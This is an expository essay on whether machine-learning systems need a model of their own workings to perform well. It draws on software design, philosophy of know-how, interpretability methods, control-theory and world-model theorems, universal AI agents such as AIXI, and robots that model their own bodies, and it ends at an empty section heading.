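# Functional abstraction in machine learning: whether a system must understand its own internal structure to perform well

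## Doing a task and knowing how it is done

Functional abstraction means describing or using a system by what it does, leaving out how it works inside. A driver uses a car this way, as a programmer uses a library routine. In machine learning, a system acquires its abilities from data instead of from a programmer who writes out the steps. This raises the question of whether a system that translates well or writes good code needs some description of its own workings to do so.

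The question matters in practice because language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, answer questions about themselves. When a user asks a model how it did a sum, it gives a fluent explanation. That explanation may be based on the processing that produced the sum, or it may be a confabulation, a sincere-sounding account with no basis in that processing. The developers often cannot tell which. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

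### Two programs that sort a list

Two programs sort the list 4, 2, 3, 1 into ascending order. The first uses bubble sort. It compares each number with the next, swaps them if they are in the wrong order, and starts again from the left until it completes a pass without a swap. After one pass the list is 2, 3, 1, 4, then 2, 1, 3, 4, then 1, 2, 3, 4. The fourth pass finds nothing to swap, so the program stops after twelve comparisons. The second program uses merge sort. It splits the list into 4, 2 and 3, 1, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front of the halves. It makes five comparisons in total.

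The two programs are functionally the same, since both take a list and return it sorted. Neither contains a description of its algorithm. The bubble sort program consists of instructions to compare and swap neighbouring items, and none of these instructions would use such a description if it existed. A programmer can identify the algorithm by reading the code, but the program would sort just as well if someone mislabelled the file "merge sort".

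Bubble sort keeps one record of its own activity, a yes-or-no marker for whether the current pass has made a swap, and this marker decides when the program stops. The marker can be read as describing the program (it has just swapped something) or the list (it was not yet in order), and the code runs identically on either reading. Much of the difficulty with language models is a similar ambiguity about whether an internal state represents the model or its input.

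Software engineers have made it a design rule that one part of a program should not depend on the internal details of another. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing up a program that prints an alphabetical index. The conventional division gave each processing step its own module. Every module then depended on the exact layout of the text in memory, so changing the layout meant changing all of them. Parnas preferred to have each module hide one design decision from the rest, a criterion known as information hiding. Other modules could request the tenth entry in alphabetical order, for example, but could not detect whether the sorting module had sorted everything at once or bit by bit as requests arrived. Parnas added that the two versions could be identical once assembled into runnable code, because that form only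 has to run, while people need other forms for changing, documenting and understanding a program. A description of how the program works is therefore useful to the people who maintain it but is not needed to run it.

Gilbert Ryle (1945) took up the human version of this question in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, where he attacked the view that an action is intelligent because the agent first considers a rule and then applies it. A clever chess player could teach a stupid opponent every maxim he knows, and the opponent could memorize them all and still play stupidly. The view also leads to a regress, because considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act required considering a rule first, that consideration would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that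 certain things are true.

That conclusion is no longer the consensus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, philosophers including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have revived the opposing view, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They can fairly reply to the regress that a person leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, without contemplating anything, yet still acts on the knowledge that turning it opens the door. One version of the revived view, modeled on computer programs, holds that to represent a task practically is to have instructions for it that one can execute. In that sense, both sorting programs represent how to sort. But they still lack a self-representation, an internal state that carries information about the system itself and that the system uses as such, because their instructions are about lists. The question about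 machines therefore doesn't depend on settling the dispute over Ryle.

The phrase most often used for this idea, "competence without comprehension", comes from Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009). Alan Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without any grasp of what arithmetic is. A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and gets more food as a result, without understanding why it does this. Dennett treats comprehension as a matter of degree, and warns that the claim that a system comprehends nothing at all becomes less persuasive as its competence grows. A system could understand both its subject and the reasons for its behaviour and still have no description of its own mechanism, much as most people can see without knowing how their eyesight works.

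### What a neural network is

A neural network is made of many simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple rule, such as turning anything negative into zero. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a network, small enough to check by hand, that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Unit A computes the first number minus the second, unit B the second minus the first, and unit C the sum of both. Each unit turns a negative result into zero, and the output is half of A + B + C. For the inputs 3 and 5, the units hold 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 5.

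The multipliers in this network (1, −1 and one half) are its weights, which stay the same whatever the input. The values 0, 2 and 8 are its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

This network adds half the gap between two numbers to half their sum, though from the outside it seems to compare them and pick one. Geiger and colleagues show how an analyst can recover the simpler description by ignoring unit C, merging A and B, and keeping only whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The resulting rule picks the first number if it is and the second if it isn't. They ask when such a simplified account is faithful to the network and when it is only a plausible story. The analyst supplies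 this account, which the three units don't need in order to run.

Researchers trained a small neural network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Sharkey and colleagues cite it because the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Nobody had designed that method, and researchers understood it only afterwards.

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a series of layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its result to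 it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token's representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers copy information from one position to another, and the layers between them compute within each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

This design gives a model information it could use to represent itself, since any layer can read what earlier layers wrote. But training does little to reward that use directly. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, stresses that models do not observe their own internal states during training and can learn only implicit associations with them.

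Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The second produces a post-trained model, an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Either stage can lead a model to produce self-descriptions. Human writing is full of people describing their thoughts, and a base model learns to continue such writing. Post-training can add true statements. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, observes that a model may correctly describe itself as transformer-based because developers trained it to, without inspecting itself. Post-training also affects what a test can find. Some of the older models in Lindsey's experiments on Anthropic's Claude were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants with the same base model but trained against refusals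 did better.

### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations, reaches high accuracy, the information is linearly accessible at that point, as *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) puts it. Probes often work because many features correspond to directions in the space of activations, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence for this. But probes only detect correlation, so they can find information that the network never uses.

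Ablation addresses that weakness. The researcher sets part of the network's activity to zero and observes how the output changes. In the toy network above, zeroing unit B on the inputs 3 and 5 lowers the output from 5 to 4, the average of the two, so B evidently adds half the difference between the inputs, which raises the average to the maximum. In a large network the results are harder to interpret, because the intervention can create conditions that did not occur in training, and the model may behave oddly for that reason alone.

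A gentler intervention is to swap activations between two runs, which most papers call activation patching. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher saves the activations from the Italy prompt, pastes some of them into the run on the France prompt, and checks whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Repeating this at every layer, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) does for emotional tone, can show where the decisive information is. The method detects only what differs between the prompts, so it cannot show where the model represents that the answer is a city. Geiger and colleagues use swaps to test explanations. They make the same swap in the network and in the algorithm that supposedly describes it, and count how often the two give the same output.

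In concept injection, a researcher adds a known concept to a model's activations and asks the model about its internal state. Lindsey records a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracts those on a control prompt to get a vector that represents "all caps". Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model processes an unrelated question introduces the concept without any text. Because the researcher knows which concept was added, they can check the model's reply against it, which they cannot do in an ordinary conversation. But the situation is artificial, unlike anything the model meets in training or in use.

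### Three questions and four grades

The question of whether a system must understand itself splits into three: whether good performance requires self-representation, what trained systems represent about themselves, and how much of that they can report. Answering one does little to settle the others. A network may well represent things about itself that its task never required, and may be unable to put them into words. On reporting, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an observer of their inputs and outputs could not get as easily.

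None of the three has a useful yes-or-no answer until one settles how much self-representation is at stake. Four grades cover the cases.

A system can regulate itself without describing itself if one part adjusts to the state of another. Elhage and colleagues found hints of this in transformers, where space in the residual stream is scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Some neurons and attention components appear to clear space by reading what other layers have written and writing back its negative, which Elhage and colleagues compare to memory management. Such a component responds to the network's own state much as a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room. The marker in bubble sort is another example of this kind of regulation.

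A model may have information about its own knowledge or behaviour, such as an estimate of whether it can answer a question or of what it would do in some situation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) lists several findings of this kind, including that models can sometimes state a policy they have learned implicitly, and that models trained to predict their own behaviour predict it better than other models do. None of this strictly requires a model to inspect its internal workings. People can predict from their past behaviour that they will lose their temper, and in one test of judgements about language, similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of a model reporting on itself.

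The grade **representation of internal states as such** requires a second-order representation, an internal state that is about another internal state and does not merely vary with it. In Lindsey's thought experiment, a model is stimulated so that it is more likely to say "love", then asked what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because the stimulation favours that word. The answer is correct, but the model may not have registered the state before producing the word. This bias is harder to use as an explanation when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought at all, since the word "yes" has nothing to do with love. When Lindsey injected the "all caps" vector into Claude Opus 4.1, the model immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best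 layer and strength, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of around zero for them. Lindsey considers the result only indirect evidence, because the experiments did not locate the second-order representation itself.

A system with **explicit knowledge of mechanism** can tell which algorithm it used, or what happened in which layer. Geiping's example concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router at each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Such a model might be asked which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Anyone with access to the computation can check the answer, and in one of the models a blind guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Models cannot accurately report such things after ordinary training, though Geiping found that they can learn to with training on the task. Language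 models also give wrong accounts of how they do arithmetic. Even a correct account is not enough to show explicit knowledge. If someone adds a line to the bubble sort program that prints "I use bubble sort", the statement is true, but the program will still print it after the algorithm is replaced with merge sort.

Meeting one grade does not imply meeting the earlier ones. Geiping's criteria deliberately do not specify how information about a layer reaches the answer. A model could therefore learn to name the right expert at layer 17 without anyone being able to tell whether it has a second-order representation of its routing or only a parallel computation that produces the same number.

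## What theorems about control and prediction require

Several theorems show that any system that does a certain job well must contain a model. The theorems define "model" differently, but in each of them it is a model of the system's environment. The system has to model itself only when its own body, actions or later choices are part of what it has to predict, so the theorems don't establish that good performance in general requires self-representation.

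### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system in which the outcome depends on both the regulator's action and the state of the rest of the system. Suppose a device in a room can heat, cool or stay off. The table gives the room temperature for each combination of weather and setting.

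| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 10 °C | 0 °C |
| Mild | 30 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Hot | 40 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome never varies and rises as the outcomes spread out. If cold, mild and hot weather are equally common, a device that always stays off produces three temperatures equally often, which gives an entropy of about 1.6 bits. A device that heats in the cold, stays off in mild weather and cools in the heat produces 20 °C every time, so the entropy is zero. This second device follows a rule, or mapping, that assigns one action to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always follows such a mapping, which is all they mean by a model.

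The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes stayed off in mild weather and sometimes cooled, so that the same weather led to two temperatures. Choosing whichever temperature was already more common overall more often would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can keep one of them and drop the rest.

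Because of that last step, the theorem covers only the simplest regulators. If the room also had a stove exactly as warm as the heater, a device that chose between the two by coin toss on cold days would regulate perfectly without following any such rule. Conant and Ashby accept this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the 1970 paper therefore does not prove the claim in its title, which is about every good regulator.

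The standard objection is that the theorem uses the word "model" too loosely. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the mapping could be a constant. If the device had a fourth setting that gave 20 °C in any weather, a device stuck on that setting would be optimal, and the theorem would count it as a model of the weather. Even the three-part rule is only a lookup from weather to setting. Nobody could use it to forecast the weather or to work out how the room would respond to a different setting, and it contains nothing about the device itself.

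### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby argued that a regulator that acts only after an error is a poor one, because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. A cow's brain has a centre that raises heat production once the blood has cooled, but normally the skin senses cold air first and the animal responds before its blood temperature drops.

Francis and Wonham's (1976) internal model principle gives a necessary condition for a controller's error to fall to zero over time. Ruffini (2025) summarises it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*: to cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, a controller must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them.

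Suppose a room loses heat at a constant rate and needs 3 units of heating to offset the loss. A controller that supplies 1 unit for every degree of error can't reach the right temperature, because at zero error it would supply no heat. It settles with the room 3 degrees too cold. A controller that keeps increasing its output while the room is too cold, and holds the output steady once the error is zero, settles at 3 units and the right temperature. When the error is zero, its accumulator produces a constant signal, which has the same form as the constant disturbance. If the heat loss rose and fell over the day, the controller would need an oscillator with a 24-hour period. Once the error is gone, it gives no further information about the disturbance, so the controller's own dynamics have to produce the cancelling signal.

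This is a much stronger sense of "model" than a lookup table, since the copy runs forward in time by itself. But the classical result is narrower in scope, covering linear systems whose rules do not change over time. Engineers have extended it to nonlinear systems, but Ruffini notes that no equally complete version is generally available without extra structural assumptions. The controller must contain a copy of the source of the disturbance, but it does not need a copy of itself.

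Ruffini offers a replacement that does not assume linearity. It measures regulation by how many bits shorter the shortest program that prints the world's output becomes when the regulator is switched on. Call this reduction Δ. Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as two programs, gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, and sets an upper bound on the probability of any such pair given the output. Each bit by which the information they share falls short of Δ roughly halves the bound. If a regulator shortens the program by 20 bits but shares only 10 bits with the world, the bound is therefore about a thousand times lower than if they shared 20. "Model" here means only shared information, which is symmetric, so the world also contains a model of the regulator in this sense.

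### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo and colleagues reconcile these agents with the idea of a good regulator by treating the model as partly an observer's construction.

In this framework, the agent has an internal state, which determines its next action and changes with each sensor reading. The environment also has a state, which changes with each action. An observer picks a "good set", the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of combinations that the joint system never leaves once it is in it.

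A thermostat with two states, heating and idle, illustrates the role of beliefs. The room warms by one degree per step when the thermostat is heating and cools by one when it is idle. The sensor reads "low" at 19 °C, "middle" at 20 °C and "high" at 21 °C. The thermostat switches on at "low", off at "high", and otherwise stays as it is. Starting from heating at 19 °C, the joint system moves to heating at 20 °C, idle at 21 °C, idle at 20 °C, and back to the start, then repeats this four-step cycle.

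The observer can now attribute a belief about the temperature to each state of the thermostat. When the thermostat is heating, the temperature is 19 or 20 °C, so the belief is "19 or 20". When it is idle, the belief is "20 or 21". These beliefs also change consistently with the evidence. Someone who believed "19 or 20" and heated the room would expect 20 or 21, and on reading "high" would conclude 21. That conclusion fits "20 or 21", the belief attributed to the thermostat in its new state, idle. The attributed belief is vaguer than the evidence allows, but the definition permits this because the agent may forget what it no longer needs. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute beliefs in this way to an agent if and only if the agent is a good regulator in their sense.

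The theorem is so general that it covers some very simple objects. A doorstop works even though it has only one state. An observer can credit it with the belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but that belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call the model trivial. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They don't yet have a way to measure the difference between the two, and they warn against concluding, as Conant and Ashby did, that a designer must start by building a model.

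The definition also covers a system that regulates itself, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. Even then, the beliefs an observer attributes to the system are about its environment. The system's state determines which belief the observer attributes, but that state is never part of the belief's content. On this account, an animal can keep its temperature in range even if the only beliefs an observer needs to attribute to it are about the air and the sun.

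### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues require more than steady regulation. Their agent must reach whatever goal it is given, across a wide range of goals. They show that the choices of an agent that can do this reveal the probabilities that govern its environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, whose rules do not change. The agent sees the state fully, has at least two actions, and does not randomise. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ reaches each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. A world model here is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next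 state.

The proof is a way of questioning the agent. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and nobody but the agent has had a chance to learn this. The questioner offers a choice of two goals: press the button ten times and see the door open at most r times, or press it ten times and see it open more than r times. The agent's first move reveals which goal it is pursuing. With r = 2, the first goal succeeds with probability 0.38 and the second with 0.62, so a perfect agent goes for the second. With r = 3, the first succeeds with probability 0.65, and the agent switches. The switch at 3 out of 10 tells the questioner that P is about 0.3. More presses give a finer estimate, and an imperfect agent blurs the switching point without hiding it. The error obeys

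|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent with n = 51 gives P to within 0.1. With a failure rate of one half, the margin is 0.14 at n = 51 and 0.014 at n = 5,001. An agent that is competent over long sequences must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

Nothing about P can be recovered if every goal must be met immediately after the first action, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is. The recovered model may also miss rare transitions, since a small absolute error can be many times the size of a tiny probability. The assumption of uniform competence turned out to matter less. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals, and the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n.

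Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. Agents may randomise, provided that δ is below one half. At one half the method breaks down, because an agent can meet the standard by tossing a fair coin between the two goals, and its choices then reveal nothing. The agent may also see its environment only in part, or not at all, because the goals refer to the real state of the world and an agent can reach one without noticing. In the proof, the best strategy is to move at random after the first step, so only the first choice requires knowledge of P. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing anything. The result might also fail if agents were penalised for slowness.

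Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in the agent's choices, but they do not prove that the agent plans with it. Their method uses only those choices, so it extracts the same model from any two agents that choose alike, however differently they work inside. The result therefore cannot show that an agent must represent its own internal workings.

The theorem can require general agents to represent their own bodies. If the position of a robot's arm is part of the state, then P covers how the arm moves when the motors run, and a general agent must have that information. Engineers have built robots that learn such a model. The theorem treats the arm like any other object in the world. It does not require the agent to predict which action it will choose, because P takes the action as given.

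### Agents inside and outside their world

AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is an extreme case of this separation. It considers every computable process that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action that starts the plan with the highest expected reward. It predicts its own later choices by assuming it will take the best action at every step. It needs unlimited computation, so it serves as a theoretical ideal.

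*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI, the usual standard for ideal intelligence, to a person playing a video game, who acts through buttons and a screen and has no reason to think that the game is simulating them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI, and it cannot have a self-model within the theory.

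*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, a counterpart to AIXI that predicts its own behavior. Besides hypotheses about its environment, Self-AIXI keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about its own policy, the rule by which it acts, and updates them by observing its actions. When choosing an action, AIXI works out the best possible continuation after each option, whereas Self-AIXI predicts how it would actually continue and takes the option with the highest expected reward. Its later predictions take into account the small improvement from each choice, so it learns the continuations that AIXI has to search for again at every step.

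Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if its hypotheses include its own policy and if deviating from that policy for one action never leaves it much further from the optimum than following it would. They conjectured that the second condition holds except in exotic cases. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the assumptions behind the optimality proof unjustified and proposes having the agent occasionally act at random. One can then prove, without those assumptions, that the agent ends up within a small margin of the optimum. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

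If the repaired theorem is the right one to apply, an agent with a model of its own policy and one without it end up performing about equally well. The self-model is therefore optional for an agent with unlimited computation, but it reduces the search needed, which matters a great deal for any real machine. Self-AIXI's self-model is also quite limited, since it predicts the agent's actions without needing to represent the computation that produces them.

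Including an agent among its own hypotheses has proved difficult. The obvious approach is to predict actions and observations together, as one stream from one source. Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent that does this, joint AIXI, in a world where the reward always equals the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1. For some sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on this simple rule. An adversary chooses those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce them itself. A standard correction that makes its probabilities add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment. They favour reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. With such an oracle, an agent can be one of its own hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*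 (2025) applies these oracles to Self-AIXI, and remarks that people similarly make plans without knowing which strategy they will finally follow.

Self-prediction becomes hard to avoid when other agents are predicting the system. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that an agent with an accurate model of another must also model what the other believes about it. Their agents predict their own actions as part of the universe, so each action they take is also evidence about agents that resemble them. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program must each cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that expects its twin to choose as it does will cooperate, and it earns more than an agent that treats the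 two choices as independent and defects.

Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is rational, since the agent's choice does not cause its twin's. The difference in reward is undisputed, though, and makes this the clearest case in this literature of a self-model that increases an agent's reward. The benefit comes from knowing that the other program will act the same way, which an agent can know without knowing how either program works.

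### Limits on self-description

A system that has reason to model itself still cannot do so completely. One limit comes from counting. A memory of three bits has eight possible states. If two of the bits record the state of the whole memory, the record can take only four values, so at least two states must share a record. A three-bit record could distinguish all eight states, but it would be the memory itself, with no room for anything else. The same holds for any finite memory. Particular states may have short descriptions, as a memory full of zeros does, but no record smaller than the memory can distinguish all its states. Demski and Garrabrant make the related point that an agent inside its world is smaller than that world, and so cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it.

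A program's source code is a different matter, because it is fixed and can be much smaller than the memory the program uses when it runs. It might seem that a program containing its own text would need a copy within the copy, and so on forever. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that it does not. His recursion theorem implies that any program can be rewritten so that it obtains its own source code and computes with it. The trick works in English too:

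Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction produces the line they are reading. They copy the quoted part twice, once without quotation marks and once with them, so it doesn't need to contain another copy of itself. Programmers call a program that prints itself this way a quine.

Having a program's code does not guarantee being able to predict what it will do. Suppose a procedure could take any program and correctly predict whether it will output 0 or 1. Someone could then write a program that obtains its own code, applies the procedure to itself, and outputs the opposite of the prediction. The prediction would be wrong, so no such procedure exists. This is a version of the argument Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. The argument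 rules out a general method, but particular programs can still be predicted. For example, it is easy to prove that bubble sort finishes. A time limit does not remove the problem, because if a predictor always answers within a million steps, a program that runs it and then outputs the opposite takes only slightly longer.

Even correct self-knowledge can lead an agent to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Given enough time to search, it always finds one and takes the $5.

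The agent goes wrong because of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If it found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5. Both halves would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, it can prove the statement. So the agent finds a proof and takes the $5. A similar problem arises with probabilities. An agent certain that it will take the $10 cannot calculate the expected value of taking the $5 in the usual way, because that requires dividing by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero.

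A self-model that helps a system act must therefore leave out most of the system. It has to fit in part of the system's memory, give its answer sooner than running the whole system would, and leave open the choices the system has yet to make. Such a self-model is a functional abstraction. A phone's battery gauge is a crude example. It reduces the chemistry of the cell to a single percentage, which the phone can use to decide when to dim its screen.

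## Systems built with a model of themselves

The theorems leave self-models optional for most tasks, but engineers have built them into robots and neural networks and measured the benefits. Self-models help mainly when a system's body changes, when the system must control one of its own processes, or when other agents have to predict it. Most of these models represent what a part of the system does, such as where a foot ends up when a motor turns, but not how the part works.

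### Robots that infer their own bodies

Most robots plan their movements with a mathematical model of the body that an engineer wrote. When a leg breaks, the model is wrong and the plans fail. A robot without a model can search for a new gait by trial and error, but that takes hundreds or thousands of attempts on the physical machine, which is slow and risks further damage.

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body from a few movements. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but started with no information about how its limbs fitted together. It first made a random movement and recorded how its main body tilted. A search program then generated simulated bodies and kept 15 candidates whose predicted tilt was close to the recorded tilt.

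Very different bodies can produce the same tilt, so the robot next looked for a movement for which the candidates predicted different tilts. If one candidate predicts 5 degrees and another predicts 20, the measured tilt will count against at least one of them. The robot made the most informative movement it could find, compared the predictions with its sensor readings, and revised the candidates to fit all the readings so far. After 16 of these cycles, it took the most accurate candidate, searched in simulation for a way to move forward, and used that gait on the ground.

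The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed the cycle from its best earlier model, this time keeping the arrangement of limbs and revising only their sizes. It found that one leg had become shorter and devised a different gait that kept it moving forward.

To measure the value of choosing movements, the engineers compared the robot with two versions that moved at random. All three made 16 movements and ran roughly 250,000 simulations.

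| | Random movements, all modelling at the end | Random movements, modelling after each | Chosen movements, modelling after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

All three versions had a self-model, so the table shows the benefit of learning the model by experiment. A cruder test shows the benefit of having one at all. Thirty gaits planned on the self-model moved the robot forward fairly consistently, while 30 random behaviours did not. The planned gaits did not always cover the predicted distance, which the engineers attributed mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way.

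Even with chosen movements, 17 of the 30 runs ended with a model of the wrong body. The robot could not check its model against its real body, but it could measure how much its candidate models still differed. This measure correlated modestly with the real error (a rank correlation of 0.43), and the engineers used it to pick the model for the walking tests.

The Cornell robot's candidate models were explicit simulations that people could inspect by eye. Later robots learned the body model with a neural network. Kwiatkowski and Lipson's 2019 robot arm, for example, learned its model from movements that served no particular task. Models of this type typically predicted only a few things, such as the position of the hand. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether the robot's body would occupy any given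 point in space at given joint angles. A planner can use it to check every point on a shelf and reject any movement that would put the elbow through it. The model was accurate to about one percent of the workspace, and the robot also used it to detect, locate and recover from damage.

Visual self-models of this kind relied on several depth cameras. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) replaced them with two-dimensional video. Its model also lets the robot calculate how a small change in each motor command would shift its body, so it can find the right command through repeated small corrections. But the method needed clean silhouettes of the robot against a white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tested it on noisy images and on a 3D-printed robot in cluttered scenes, and added a stage that removes noise and separates the robot from its surroundings before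 the image reaches the self-model.

A robot outside a laboratory may have no external camera to record its movements. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a legged robot that used a camera on its body to learn how motor commands would move it, without joint sensors or prior knowledge of its shape. The robot detected damaged parts by comparing its predicted motion with its actual motion.

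These self-models describe the structure of the robot's body but leave out the program that controls it. The Cornell robot had to find out which limb was attached to which, but it could not have used its self-model to explain how it searched for gaits.

### A map of the agent's own attention

Attention is a harder case because it is part of how a system processes information rather than part of its body. According to attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano has developed since 2011, a simplified model of attention helps the brain control it, much as a model of the body helps the brain control an arm. Wilterson and Graziano tested the idea in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (2021), using a small network that learned a game of catch.

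The agent has to move a paddle under a ball that falls through a grid of 10 by 10 pixels in ten steps and changes direction at an unpredictable moment. Random noise covers the grid except inside a movable window of 3 by 3 pixels, which plays the part of attention. A second grid of the same size, the attention schema, shows where the window currently is but contains nothing about the ball. Because the schema represents the state of attention itself, it comes close to the grade of self-representation in which one internal state is about another.

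The agent gains half a point for each step when the ball is inside the window and loses half a point for each step when it is outside, so its tracking score over ten steps can range from −5 to 5. Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents for 150,000 games each. Agents with the schema scored about 3.5, which means the ball was in the window on an average of 8.5 steps. Agents trained with the second grid blank throughout scored only about 0.4, or 5.4 steps. Agents with the schema also caught about seven balls in ten, far more than agents without it.

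The agents without a schema had the information they needed, since the window is the only patch of the main grid without noise, and an agent could in principle learn to find it there. The schema supplied the window's location in a form that a small network, with three layers of 200 units, could use at once. Wilterson and Graziano accept that an agent with a larger network or longer training might have learned the task without a schema. Their result is therefore about how hard the task is to learn. Self-AIXI's model of its own policy is useful for a similar reason.

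The designers also built the schema into the agent, leaving the network to learn only the schema's predictive part, such as how the window would move after each action. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) examined whether a network would form a schema on its own. They found that a schema emerges when attention cannot be controlled without one, and that this schema contains only hints about the state of attention.

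The schema in the catch game represents the window's position but not how the window removes noise. According to Graziano's theory, people's model of their own attention similarly leaves out neurons and synapses, which is why they describe their attention as a nonphysical awareness that can take hold of things. The theory is one of many about consciousness, and an agent playing catch can't confirm it. But it illustrates how a self-model could work very well for control and still lead its owner to badly misdescribe the mechanism.

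### Agents that others can predict

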